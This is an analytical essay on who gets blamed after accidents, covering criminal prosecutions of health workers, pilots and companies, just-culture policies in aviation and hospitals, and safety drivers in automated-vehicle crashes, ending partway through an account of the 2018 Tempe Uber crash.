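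Under a further change that took effect on 29 June 2026, an organization commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority, according to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary. This should help prosecutors when one manager ignored an obvious danger, but it will help little when the harm came from many small decisions, because they still have to show that one senior manager committed an offence.

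Companies also have more to bargain with than a nurse or driver, who can offer a prosecutor little except a guilty plea. Boeing paid to avoid prosecution over the 737 MAX, while one of its technical pilots stood trial.

### Counts of prosecutions

The figure most often quoted for aviation is 57 prosecutions worldwide between 1956 and 2009, or about one a year. AIN's *Criminalization of Aviation Accidents Is a Genuine Concern* (2025) takes it from a book on the subject. Nobody has counted the accidents that could have led to charges, so the figure doesn't show how often accidents lead to prosecution. The defendants include managers, manufacturers and suppliers as well as pilots and controllers. A Flight Safety Foundation working group (2007) also noticed prosecutors charging regulators, designers and airport directors.

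Pilots may suffer in ways that a count of prosecutions doesn't show. *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases* (Choi, 2025) notes that in the United States, Britain and South Korea, breaking a flying rule often leads to a suspended licence and no criminal case. A prosecution can also be a severe penalty in itself. After a collision over the Amazon killed 154 people in 2006, Brazil detained two American pilots for 71 days. The case against them lasted 18 years, until a judge dismissed it because the time limit had expired.

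Cases in medicine have been counted much more thoroughly. *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* (Griffiths, 2026) examines all 192 known cases of possible manslaughter by health workers that reached the Crown Prosecution Service between 2007 and early 2018. The 290 suspects included 109 doctors, 107 nurses and 54 organizations, mostly hospitals. Prosecutors took 12 of the cases (6%) to court, with 18 health workers as defendants. The NHS estimates that safety incidents cause about 11,000 avoidable patient deaths a year, so there was roughly one prosecution for every 10,000 such deaths. There have been only three more prosecutions since early 2018.

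About half of the cases involved a momentary mistake, and Griffiths found that none of these led to a prosecution. In one case, a nurse on an understaffed and overcrowded ward knew that a patient was allergic to penicillin, forgot, and gave it anyway. The real pattern may be less clear-cut, because Griffiths had no details of the error in 47 cases and relied heavily on news reports and other public records for the rest. A trial brings out a lot of evidence of bad conduct, so a case that reached court is likely to look worse than one that did not. Even so, the figures count strongly against the belief, common among British doctors, that an honest slip could easily get them prosecuted.

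The findings are less reassuring about organizations, which made up nearly a fifth of the suspects. Griffiths notes that it is hard to gather enough evidence to charge a hospital trust. In 2016 a judge directed the acquittal of the first trust to stand trial for corporate manslaughter.

In ordinary British workplaces, prosecutions have shifted sharply towards more senior staff. Hansard, the record of Parliament, lists 162 charges against ordinary employees and 42 against managers and foremen between 1976 and September 1979. SHP's *Signs of shift in prosecution policy* (2012) and Birketts' *Prosecutions of directors more than doubled* (2018) give more recent figures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator.

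| Year | Employees | Directors and senior managers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 26 prosecuted | 5 convicted |
| 2010/11 | 8 prosecuted | 35 convicted |
| 2015/16 | 1 prosecuted | 46 prosecuted, 34 convicted |

Directors usually have far more control over a workplace than the people who work in it, and they are legally liable only if the company's offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect. Birketts, a law firm that advises companies, nevertheless complains that the HSE often ignores "more culpable employees".

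These numbers are weak evidence about large organizations. The lawyers Verrico and Steele counted 23 convictions of directors and managers in 2018/19 and could not trace any to a large company (*Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management*). In a small firm, the director may also be the operator. Brian Timmins, one of the bosses in Holder's list of jail sentences, was running an industrial shredder himself when a worker died in it. The HSE also does not investigate train or air crashes.

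Juries may be harder on companies than on people. Only 74% of the directors and managers prosecuted in 2015/16 were convicted, against about 95% of defendants in health and safety cases generally. Kingsley Napley attributes this to individuals contesting charges that companies usually admit, and to jurors' reluctance to convict a person. If so, companies escape punishment mainly because prosecutors don't charge them with the most serious offences.

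Dismissal is surely much more common than prosecution, but there seem to be no usable counts of dismissals after accidents in any industry. Employers have little reason to publish them, and some departures end in confidential agreements, so the evidence is anecdotal. In *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney, 2024), a nurse described colleagues who almost lost their jobs after surgery on the wrong part of a patient's body, though managers said they had done everything right.

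### RaDonda Vaught and her hospital

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for 75-year-old Charlene Murphey. She overrode the controls on an electronic drug cabinet, took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and injected it. Murphey died the next day. Vaught told the doctors as soon as she realised her mistake and made a full report within hours. The hospital dismissed her about a week later.

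Vanderbilt was much less open. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*, the hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. It told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes, and its settlement with her family barred them from discussing the case publicly. The error came to light only in November 2018, in a federal inspection report. The government then threatened to suspend the hospital's Medicare payments but relented when Vanderbilt submitted a plan of correction, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Vanderbilt nurse indicted on reckless homicide charge after fatal medication error*.

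At first, Tennessee's health department had decided that the complaint against Vaught needed no action. It later reopened the case, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison and received three years' probation.

The prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored one warning after another, including the words on the vial, and denied that they were attacking nursing. Her lawyer replied that she had done nothing out of the ordinary and that the hospital's systems were partly to blame. The American Nurses Association called the verdict "a dangerous precedent". Murphey's son told the sentencing hearing that his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to jail.

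Overriding the cabinet is weak evidence against Vaught, because the nurses in Dekeseredy's study described overrides as part of everyday care. Failing to read the vial is stronger evidence, since nothing prevented her from reading it. Vaught was at fault, and some sanction was reasonable. She was still a scapegoat, because she admitted her error and received a criminal record, while the hospital did not report the death and had to complete a corrective plan. The hospital's failure to report was more than a momentary lapse, but it led to no criminal charge.

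### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and Isabel Amaro

Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, had misdiagnosed him and did not reassess him properly on a day when the hospital was short of staff and its computer system had failed. In 2015 a jury convicted her and a nurse, Isabel Amaro, of manslaughter. Both received suspended prison sentences, and the hospital was not charged.

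A medical tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, considered this too lenient for someone guilty of manslaughter, and Jack's parents also wanted her career to end. The High Court struck her off in January 2018, and many doctors protested. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision that August, so she could eventually practise again, though her conviction still stands.

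Amaro fared worse. Doctors had raised more than £200,000 for Bawa-Garba's legal costs, while Amaro had no lawyer at her tribunal, which struck her off. She never appealed against her conviction, although Griffiths considers the mitigating factors similar to Bawa-Garba's. Griffiths found that every medical manslaughter case reported from the Court of Appeal concerned a doctor, even though the prosecuted cases involved seven nurses and ten doctors. The two women did different jobs and made different mistakes, but comparing them is about as close as real cases come to a test of Perrow's claim that powerful professions protect their members. The medical profession's power made little difference to the trial but greatly affected what happened afterwards.

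### The captain of the Costa Concordia

Francesco Schettino, captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, is much harder to defend. On 13 January 2012 he took the ship close to the Italian island of Giglio as a salute, and it struck a rock. He delayed the order to abandon ship and left while passengers were still on board. Thirty-two people died. A court sentenced him to 16 years for manslaughter, causing a shipwreck and abandoning his passengers, and Italy's highest court upheld the sentence in 2017.

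Schettino's employer, Costa Crociere, paid €1 million in an agreement that spared it a criminal trial. The company's crisis manager, who was on shore that night, negotiated a sentence of two years and ten months, and four crew members negotiated shorter sentences, the shortest being 18 months. Schettino was therefore the only person to stand trial, and his lawyers called him a scapegoat.

He had control of the ship, knew the rocks were there and chose to go near them, so a long sentence was defensible whatever the company had done. The complaint about the company is stronger, because it had approved a similar pass by the same ship five months earlier. A trial would have examined how far its managers encouraged such passes.

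### The managers convicted over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, many of them children. Peter Nielsen, a controller at the Swiss company Skyguide, was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated. Maintenance work had disabled part of the collision warning system and the main telephone lines. Nielsen noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend just as their cockpit equipment issued an instruction to climb.

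In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended one-year sentences and a project manager paid a fine. Nielsen could not be tried because a man whose wife and children had died in the collision had stabbed him to death at his home in 2004. His absence makes the case a weaker model for punishing the people behind a latent condition than it appears.

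### Air France and Airbus on trial

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew did not recognise the stall, and the Airbus A330 fell into the sea with 228 people on board.

The families' lawyers argued that Air France and Airbus both knew of the problem with the probes, and that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. The companies blamed the pilots. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed against the acquittal.

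On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible". According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which is trivial for businesses of their size. Both said they would appeal.

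The two courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes. They disagreed about whether the pilots' mistakes broke the causal link between the companies' mistakes and the deaths, or were themselves a result of the companies' mistakes. The view that they were a result is more convincing for pilots who had no training for the emergency. However, "solely" is too strong as a description of causes, because other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

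Daniele Lamy, who leads an association of victims' families, welcomed the ruling because it put safety above economic considerations. In Rio de Janeiro, Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son, told reporters he was still not satisfied. Four months later, another Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair and imposed the same fine over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026).

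French law helps explain these convictions. Since 2000, a person who contributed indirectly to a death has been guilty only if the fault was serious, while a company can be guilty through ordinary negligence. Legislators can therefore reverse criminal law's tendency to hold individuals liable before companies.

A less flattering possibility is that courts convict managers or companies mainly when no operator is left to try. Vaught, Bawa-Garba and Schettino survived their accidents and received sentences at least as heavy as anyone else's. In the Überlingen and Air France cases, where courts convicted managers or companies, the operators had died before the trial. Five famous cases are too few to prove this, but it would be worth checking in a larger sample.

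### Does prosecution stop people reporting mistakes?

Professional bodies object to these trials mainly because they expect frightened staff to hide their errors. Hassan Shahidi (2019), the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, warned of a "chilling effect" after Swiss courts convicted three air traffic controllers within a year over operational incidents, most recently one in which nobody was hurt.

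Most of the evidence concerns what people say they would do. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one American hospital in the months after Vaught's conviction. All of them thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors, and some described being disciplined for small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. With only eight volunteers, the study can't show how common this is. Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses already feared individual blame for systemic errors before the verdict.

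A larger survey of nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, found that 50 to 60% would rather not report an error than face consequences such as legal trouble, an angry manager, a reputation as a troublemaker or looking incompetent in front of colleagues. Nurses seem to fear reactions at work about as much as legal trouble, so ending prosecutions might not reduce underreporting much.

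In 2011 Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse in Seattle, killed herself seven months after making a drug miscalculation that led to a child's death. Her hospital had dismissed her, but she had not faced criminal charges. In a survey of Washington State nurses soon afterwards, close to a third said they hesitated to report errors because of punitive measures and managers' reactions.

Counts of actual reports would be much better evidence. Safety specialists usually cite the Netherlands, where air traffic controllers reportedly filed half as many incident reports in the year after prosecutors charged three of them over a near-collision at Schiphol airport in 1998. A fall that large is hard to dismiss, but it comes from one organization, and reports can also fall because there are fewer incidents or because a union is protesting. The pilots' union ALPA observes in *Criminal Liability & Aircraft Accident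 Investigation* that countries willing to jail pilots and controllers tend to have worse accident rates, but acknowledges that this doesn't show cause and effect. The union suggests that people turn to the courts when regulators fail to act after an accident, so weak regulation could lead to both more accidents and more prosecutions.

Prosecution may also make people more careful, as its defenders hope. One nurse in Dekeseredy's study said she would now think harder before overriding a drug cabinet. Others had stopped accepting spoken orders from doctors and waited for written ones, which may prevent some errors but also delays treatment.

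Fear of punishment probably keeps many errors hidden, but nobody has shown how much prosecution adds to the fear of losing one's job. Criminal investigations can also uncover errors. Griffiths found that some of the deaths in the prosecutors' files would not have come to light without a criminal investigation, because nobody had referred them to a coroner.

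## Just culture and whether it has changed who is blamed

The core of just culture is an employer's promise not to punish honest errors, so that staff don't hide them out of fear. Recklessness and deliberate harm can still be punished. Many airlines, air traffic control agencies, railways and hospitals have adopted some version of it since the late 1990s. Its supporters expect it to bring in more reports and to treat staff more fairly. It could easily increase reporting without making treatment fairer, because people may willingly report near misses and still lose their jobs after a death.

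### From confidential reports to tests of culpability

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) reports that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an identical clearance several weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. The crew had reported this only within United.

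The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975, and it opened in April 1976. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA provided the money and the immunity, and NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, ran the programme. NASA's newsletter for the programme, *CALLBACK*, describes it as designed to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. Increased air traffic must account for some of the growth in reports over the two decades after it opened. Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA can waive its penalty for an inadvertent violation that the pilot has reported.

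By the 1990s many safety specialists were calling for a "no-blame" culture. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason called this a step forward but objected that it gave managers no way to tell a culpable act from a blameless one. Reason had proposed a set of questions for this in his 1997 book on organizational accidents. Investigators ask them separately about each unsafe act:

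1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is probably a crime such as sabotage.
2. Had the person taken drugs or alcohol, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure, and was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct?
4. Could someone equally competent, qualified and well motivated have made the same error in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test, and if the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless.
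5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This does not prove guilt but may point to a need for training or counselling.

Reason later added a foresight test, which comes before the substitution test. The test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely.

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought these ideas to hospitals. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) distinguished human error, negligence, recklessness and the knowing violation of a rule. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he used the three categories that most hospitals now know: human error, which is inadvertent; at-risk behaviour, a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is acceptable; and reckless behaviour, a choice to put others in harm's way. Under this scheme, managers should support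 people who make errors, coach those who take shortcuts and punish only those who are reckless.

Under this scheme, workers who break a rule on purpose are not automatically to blame. In one of Marx's examples, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. The worker turns off the lights to let the patient rest and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rules require doing so at the bedside. There, the worker puts the patient's name on a stray tube, and the patient later reacts badly to a transfusion. The worker broke the rule knowingly but saw no significant risk in it. If the hospital punishes every deliberate violation, the next person to do this will say they labelled the tubes at the bedside, and nobody will find out how the mix-up happened.

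Marx's scheme also disregards the outcome of an error. He describes a Texas hospital that had until recently given nurses points for medication errors and could dismiss a nurse who scored more than 55. An error that did no harm added 5 points for outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. Because of this outcome bias, a careful nurse whose patient died could lose the job, while a drunk nurse whose patient was unharmed might score under 20.

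### The questions applied to the driver at the red signal

In the hypothetical case, a train driver near the end of an extended night shift passed a red signal that was hard to see and killed a passenger. Which category the driver's action falls into depends on details the case doesn't include.

| What the driver was doing | Reason's questions | Marx's category | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost concentration and braked late | Probably passes the substitution test | Human error | Support the driver; change the signal and the roster |
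| Approached too fast, as most drivers there do to keep to time | Knowing violation, perhaps one that the timetable encouraged | At-risk behaviour | Coach all the drivers; change the timetable |
| Was reading a phone | Fails the foresight test | Probably reckless | Discipline |

The result in the first row depends on how the test is worded. Reason's test is whether another driver *could* have made the same error. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's track, uses a version from *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (Parlett, 2013), where the test is whether others *would* have done the same. Any tired driver could miss that signal, so Reason's wording clears the driver. But most of the drivers who complained about the signal had presumably stopped at it, so the driver might not be cleared under Network Rail's version.

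Fatigue is also a problem for the foresight test. The Global Aviation Information Network gives exhaustion from working a double shift as an example of what may make a person culpable under the test. That is fair to a driver who volunteered for the extra hours to earn more money, but not to one whose employer imposed them. An investigator who asks only whether the driver knew they were tired will miss this difference.

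The questions can also apply to the manager at the track owner who ignored the drivers' reports. Reason intended them for different people at different points in the sequence of events, and Parlett tells investigators to work through the flowchart separately for each employee involved. But the flowchart covers only unsafe acts that the investigation has already identified. If the investigation examines only the driver's actions, the driver may be treated fairly while the manager's conduct goes unexamined. In this case the two work for different companies, so neither employer's policy covers both.

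Applying the substitution test to the manager could excuse the manager as well as the driver, because another manager with the same budget and the same complaints might well have left the signal where it was. In a company with uniformly poor managers, the test could excuse everyone.

### The runway collision at Los Angeles

On the evening of 1 February 1991, Robin Wascher, a controller at Los Angeles airport, told a small SkyWest aircraft to wait on a runway. After several distractions she forgot it was there and cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land on the same runway, where the two aircraft collided. Asterisk's *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash*, by the aviation writer Kyra Dempsey, puts the death toll at 35, including two passengers who died later in hospital.

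Early press coverage focused on Wascher. The Los Angeles Times' *Controller Seemed Confused, Harried in Tape of Conversation* reported that she twice failed to answer the USAir pilot before clearing him to land. The NTSB (1991) did not dispute her mistake, but it identified the probable cause as the tower managers' failure to provide enough redundancy and the FAA's failure to direct and oversee them. In the same statement, it described her loss of awareness as a result of these failures.

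The board reached this finding by examining how the tower handled flight progress strips, the paper slips controllers used to track each aircraft. National rules required each strip to pass through the ground controller, who would mark the runway on it, but the Los Angeles tower had dropped this step. That night a colleague misplaced the strip for a third aircraft, and Wascher had to spend time looking for it. Without the strip, she also mistook that aircraft for the one she had left on the runway. The NTSB concluded that somebody would have noticed the missing strip earlier under the national procedure. FAA inspectors had evaluated the tower in 1989 and 1990 without noticing that it omitted the step.

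Wascher's record makes this case harder than it usually appears. Asterisk calls her an average controller with an average record, and her colleagues said it could have happened to any of them. But six weeks before the collision, her supervisor had watched her work and recorded that she lost awareness of aircraft separation and misidentified an aircraft. Both problems recurred on the night of the collision. The supervisor had discussed them with her but done nothing else, and he told the board's hearing that he was not completely clear what one of the programme's key terms meant. On Reason's last question, her history pointed to more training, which was the supervisor's job to arrange. The NTSB therefore recommended better training for supervisors.

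Nobody punished Wascher, and she declined an offer to return to the tower. She had helped the inquiry from the first hour, when she realised which aircraft was missing and told her supervisor. Asterisk contrasts this with a Canadian inquiry into an airliner that ran out of fuel in 1983. A judge led that inquiry and could recommend prosecutions. The captain said that the maintenance department had cleared the aircraft to fly without working fuel gauges, but everyone else present denied it. Dempsey suspects that the captain gave this account because he feared prosecution.

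The collision came six years before Reason's book, so just-culture policies can't have caused the finding. The board had reached a similar conclusion after a collision at Atlanta, when it faulted the FAA for procedures that made no allowance for occasional lapses. Dempsey credits this way of investigating for the run without a fatal American airline crash from 2009 until a collision near Washington in January 2025. It probably helped, but so did better aircraft, simulators and collision warnings, and nobody has separated their effects.

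### What the law protects

International aviation law protects evidence more than it protects the people involved. Under Annex 13, states may not release an investigation's witness statements, cockpit recordings or medical information for purposes other than investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that and future investigations. Annex 19 gives similar protection to data from reporting schemes.

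This protection failed in New Zealand after an Ansett airliner crashed near Palmerston North in 1995, killing four people. Investigators handed the cockpit voice recorder to prosecutors, as Dekker (2008) recounts in *Just culture*. The pilots' colleagues sued to stop the police from using it, but lost. Pilots then began disabling the recorders on their flights, until the country changed its law.

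The European Union went further in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It defines just culture in law and requires aviation staff to report certain kinds of incident. In return, employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, and states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they know about only because somebody reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

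These exceptions are narrow and should not cover an ordinary lapse. National criminal law still applies, however, which is a larger gap in the protection. After a fatal crash, the authorities also don't need a controller's report to learn that something went wrong. The regulation therefore protects a controller less after a disaster, when the pressure to find a culprit is strongest, than after an incident that nobody else noticed.

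Hospitals mostly rely on their own just-culture policies, which don't bind anyone outside the hospital. Such a policy at RaDonda Vaught's hospital could have saved her job but could not have stopped Tennessee from prosecuting her. The same applies to Hadiza Bawa-Garba, who was prosecuted in the English courts.

### Whether hospitals became less punitive

The longest record of how American hospital staff experience blame comes from surveys run by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal body. Staff say, for example, whether they feel that their mistakes are held against them, and whether it seems that the person is being written up, rather than the problem, when an incident is reported. In 2007, an average of 43% of answers on this subject were positive. By 2018, after hospitals had been hearing about just culture for more than a decade, the average was 47%, the lowest of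 the survey's 12 topics.

The agency then revised the questionnaire. In the 2022 results, the average for "response to error" was just over 60% across 400 hospitals and about 206,000 staff. Much of the apparent jump must come from the new questions. The old version asked whether staff worried that mistakes went into their personnel files, and many did. The new version instead asks whether the unit concentrates on learning. Hospitals also volunteer for the database, so those with the worst relations between managers and staff may stay out of it.

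Hospitals that adopted just culture could have improved even if the national average did not. Marc Edwards tested this in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (2018). Of the 270 hospitals in his survey, 211 had adopted just culture, and respondents at more than half of these believed it had helped. He found no matching improvement in how staff rated their hospitals' response to error. Because adopting just culture may mean anything from a day's training for managers to a rewritten disciplinary code, the result is weak evidence against a thorough version but better evidence that the usual version changes little.

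One reason may be that managers apply the policy unevenly. Marx's firm gave hospital staff two versions of a case in which someone fails to clean their hands, one about a nurse and the other about a doctor. In the PSNet interview, he said that the staff's views of what accountability should look like were "radically different" for the two. He also found that hospitals tended to overlook a doctor's conduct if no patient was harmed. The policy should remove both biases, one based on the person's role and the other on the outcome, and Perrow would have predicted the first.

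### Mersey Care's restorative version

Dekker and others have proposed a different, "restorative" kind of just culture. Managers ask who has been hurt, what those people need and whose job it is to provide it, instead of which rule somebody broke and what they deserve. The people hurt may include the nurse or driver as well as the victim and the family. Staff still have to account for what they did, mainly by explaining it and helping to put it right.

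Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in the Liverpool area, adopted restorative just culture in 2016. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues evaluated it in *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), using interviews and the trust's figures on costs, suspensions and absence. Suspensions and dismissals fell, staff reported more adverse events, and more of them felt encouraged to seek support. Kaur and colleagues estimated the saving at about £2.5 million, roughly 1% of the trust's total costs.

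The evaluation compared the trust with its own past and had no similar trust as a control. Mersey Care also took over other organizations during these years, which the analysts had to correct for. A rise in reports could mean more openness or more incidents. The evaluators included the trust's chief executive, its head of workforce and Dekker himself, all of whom had reason to hope for a good result.

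The fall in suspensions is the most solid finding, but managers had decided to suspend fewer people, so the fall is more the policy itself than an effect of it. It does prove that an employer can cut sanctions against staff if its leaders want to, and the trust evidently kept running. The figures don't show whether patients became safer or whether senior managers were held responsible for more of what went wrong.

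### Who draws the line

Dekker's more basic objection is that Reason and Marx, in their questions, assume some acts are culpable in themselves, so that a manager only has to identify them. Dekker argues that culpability depends on who describes the act and for what purpose. For example, a surgeon who had moved from Britain to New Zealand faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The prosecution chose one description of the deaths. Other descriptions could have raised questions about how hospitals check foreign surgeons, why nobody tested the surgeon's skills, or why he had only medical students to assist him, and each suggests a different remedy.

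Dekker argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior matters more than where it is drawn. He finds a problem with each candidate he considers. A prosecutor who works inside the aviation regulator would understand flying, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident and want to blame a pilot. A professional disciplinary board has the expertise, but may sacrifice one member to protect the profession's reputation. Dekker suggests that organizations should at least involve the person's peers and not automatically have the direct supervisor handle the case first.

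He is right that somebody has to decide whether a word like "reckless" applies, just as somebody has to decide what counts as an obvious risk under the European exceptions, despite their qualifiers. But that does not make every judgement equally good. The New Zealand surgeon may have worked under bad conditions and also been incompetent, as a professional college had found in seven of his cases. Peers are biased too. In the experiment on medical AI, German doctors judged a colleague more leniently than the public did, and a dead patient's family might not regard a panel of doctors as neutral.

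Staff may experience a just-culture procedure as punishment whatever the outcome. In *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms* (2020), Heraghty, Rae and Dekker studied people who had been through their company's just-culture process after an accident. These workers found it punitive and saw it as something managers did to them. This is plausible, since the procedure begins by asking whether the person meant to cause harm and then asks about drugs and alcohol. The study does not show whether they would have preferred the old disciplinary system, in which a manager could dismiss them without asking any questions first.

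Remedies may also stay the same even when investigations change. Ivaldi, Bracco and Scala, in *Moving Beyond the Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, argue that an aviation company can investigate an accident as a failure of the system and still respond by retraining the operators, because reorganizing the work would cost too much. They give no data for this illustration, but it fits the counts of hospital recommendations, in which strong remedies were rare. They also point out that colleagues can undermine a fair reporting scheme by teasing or judging the people who use it, which rules for managers will not prevent.

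### The case that "no blame" went too far

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American doctors who had helped lead the patient safety movement, raised the opposite worry. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), they agreed that most errors are honest slips and that punishing people for them is useless. But they thought hospitals were using this as an excuse to tolerate doctors who would not follow basic safety rules. Many hospitals had spent years teaching hand hygiene and installing dispensers, yet staff still cleaned their hands only about half the time.

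In 2009, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost proposed penalties for breaking safety rules, under strict conditions. The rule must address an important danger and rest on good evidence. The hospital must have trained its staff, made the rule easy to follow, audited everyone fairly and warned people first. A doctor who still failed to clean their hands might lose the right to treat patients for a week, and a surgeon who skipped the final check before an operation might be barred from the operating theatre for two weeks.

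The penalties depart from just culture less than they seem to, because they depend on people's choices and not on whether a patient dies, and they would fall on senior doctors, whom hospitals had been reluctant to discipline. A hospital could still apply them mostly to nurses, given the double standard that Marx found, so fair audits would matter a great deal.

The proposal conflicts with the substitution test. If half the doctors in a hospital skip hand-washing, another doctor would very likely have skipped it too, so the test excuses them all. Marx answers that an organization can declare such a habit reckless, but only if it enforces the rule on everybody, including when no harm results. An employer that ignores a shortcut for years and punishes it for the first time after a death is scapegoating the person who took it.

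## Drivers and safety drivers in automated-vehicle crashes

The most tempting shortcut for a safety driver is to stop watching the road. This has no consequences on almost every trip, and if the employer rarely checks, nobody finds out until the car crashes.

The people inside an automated car can have very different duties. A safety driver is an employee who sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over when the software fails. A customer using a driver-assistance product, such as Tesla's Autopilot, is still the driver and must watch the road throughout, even though the system can steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers call this kind of system Level 2 automation. A passenger in a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, has no duty to watch the road and can do little more than ask the car to pull over.

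Unlike robotaxi passengers, whom nobody seriously blames for a crash, safety drivers and Tesla owners are both overseers, but they differ in what they know and control. A safety driver is trained and paid to stay attentive, but the employer chooses the shifts, the route and the equipment. A Tesla owner can switch the system off at any time but has no special training, and the product's name may mislead. Regulators and car experts complained that "Full Self-Driving", the name of Tesla's more advanced system, suggested that drivers could look away, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Tesla now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

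### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency is the decline in attention that comes from monitoring a usually reliable system for a long time. Psychologists knew that monitoring was difficult long before automated cars existed. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the rare double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

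In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues gave volunteers a simple flight simulator in which an automatic system looked after the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They missed very few when watching the engines was their only task, so the missed failures resulted from having other tasks at the same time.

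The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket because its satellite antenna had come loose. The officers trusted the navigation display for more than a day while the ship drifted about 17 miles off course.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews this research and concludes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They do worse when failures are rare, so a company that improves its car can also make its safety driver less dependable.

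These experiments are a good reason not to rely on a lone human as the last defence, but they are a weaker excuse for any particular driver, because the volunteers were trying to do the task and had no television to watch.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling through Tempe at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

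| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Treats her as a vehicle travelling in the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Treats her as an unknown object and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
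| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a person who was steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The company knew people did this, since its training course for safety drivers used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers.

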